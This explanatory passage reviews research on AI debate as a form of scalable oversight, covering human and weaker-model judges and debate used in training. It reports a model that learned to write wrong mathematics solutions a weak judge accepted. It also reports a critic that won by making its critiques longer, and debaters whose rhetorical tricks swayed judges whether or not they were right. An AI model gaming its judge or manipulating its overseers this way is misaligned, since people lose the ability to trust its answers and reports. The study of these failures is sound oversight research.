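In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that a debater will expose flaws the judge would have missed. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. The ordinary critique loop therefore resembles consultancy, which debate is meant to improve on.

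In early experiments, short debates about reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. Later debates did improve accuracy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but some of that gain probably came from the quotations themselves.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate, and about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

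| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate results were statistically significant. But the people who read a debate began with more wrong answers than those in the consultancy, so they had more room to improve. After the debate, more than four in ten still chose the false statement, compared with the half expected from guessing. Discussing it in a group did not improve their accuracy beyond what they had reached by reading the debate.

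Judges who felt sure were right more often. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct, but they made up only about a quarter of the judges. A user who acted on a debate only when it left her very confident would still be wrong a quarter of the time if she did as well as these judges.

Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick: extra length, impressive jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on what the judge had read first. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

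The study had too few people to show which tricks worked. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates may be less manipulative. However, training a model to win debates would involve a similar selection, so the result is relevant to training.

In both experiments, one debater always defended the truth. A user who asks two chat models about her fuse has no guarantee that either will do so. If neither model's answer mentions the capacity of the wires, the debate may focus on cost and convenience while the danger goes unnoticed.

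### Debate with weaker models as judges

Companies would like models to do the judging, because people are slow and expensive. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracy of most other models changed little when the researchers hadn't given them a belief about the topic beforehand.

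In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming or logic problems, another copy criticise the answer, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones.

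In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests a problem for lay users, who may have to trust the critic where a programmer could run the example that supposedly breaks the code.

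Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has models reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. For the fuse, such a point might be the wire's rating, which an electrician could determine in one visit.

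Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and rewarding correct answers directly, by the same measure used in sandwiching.

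Without a word limit, however, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They expect that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

It is uncertain whether any of this will work with much stronger systems. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four kinds of oversight in games, including debate and a search for hidden weaknesses in code. For a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, debate succeeded most often. But every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger, so a method that passes its tests with one model needs to be retested with the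 next.
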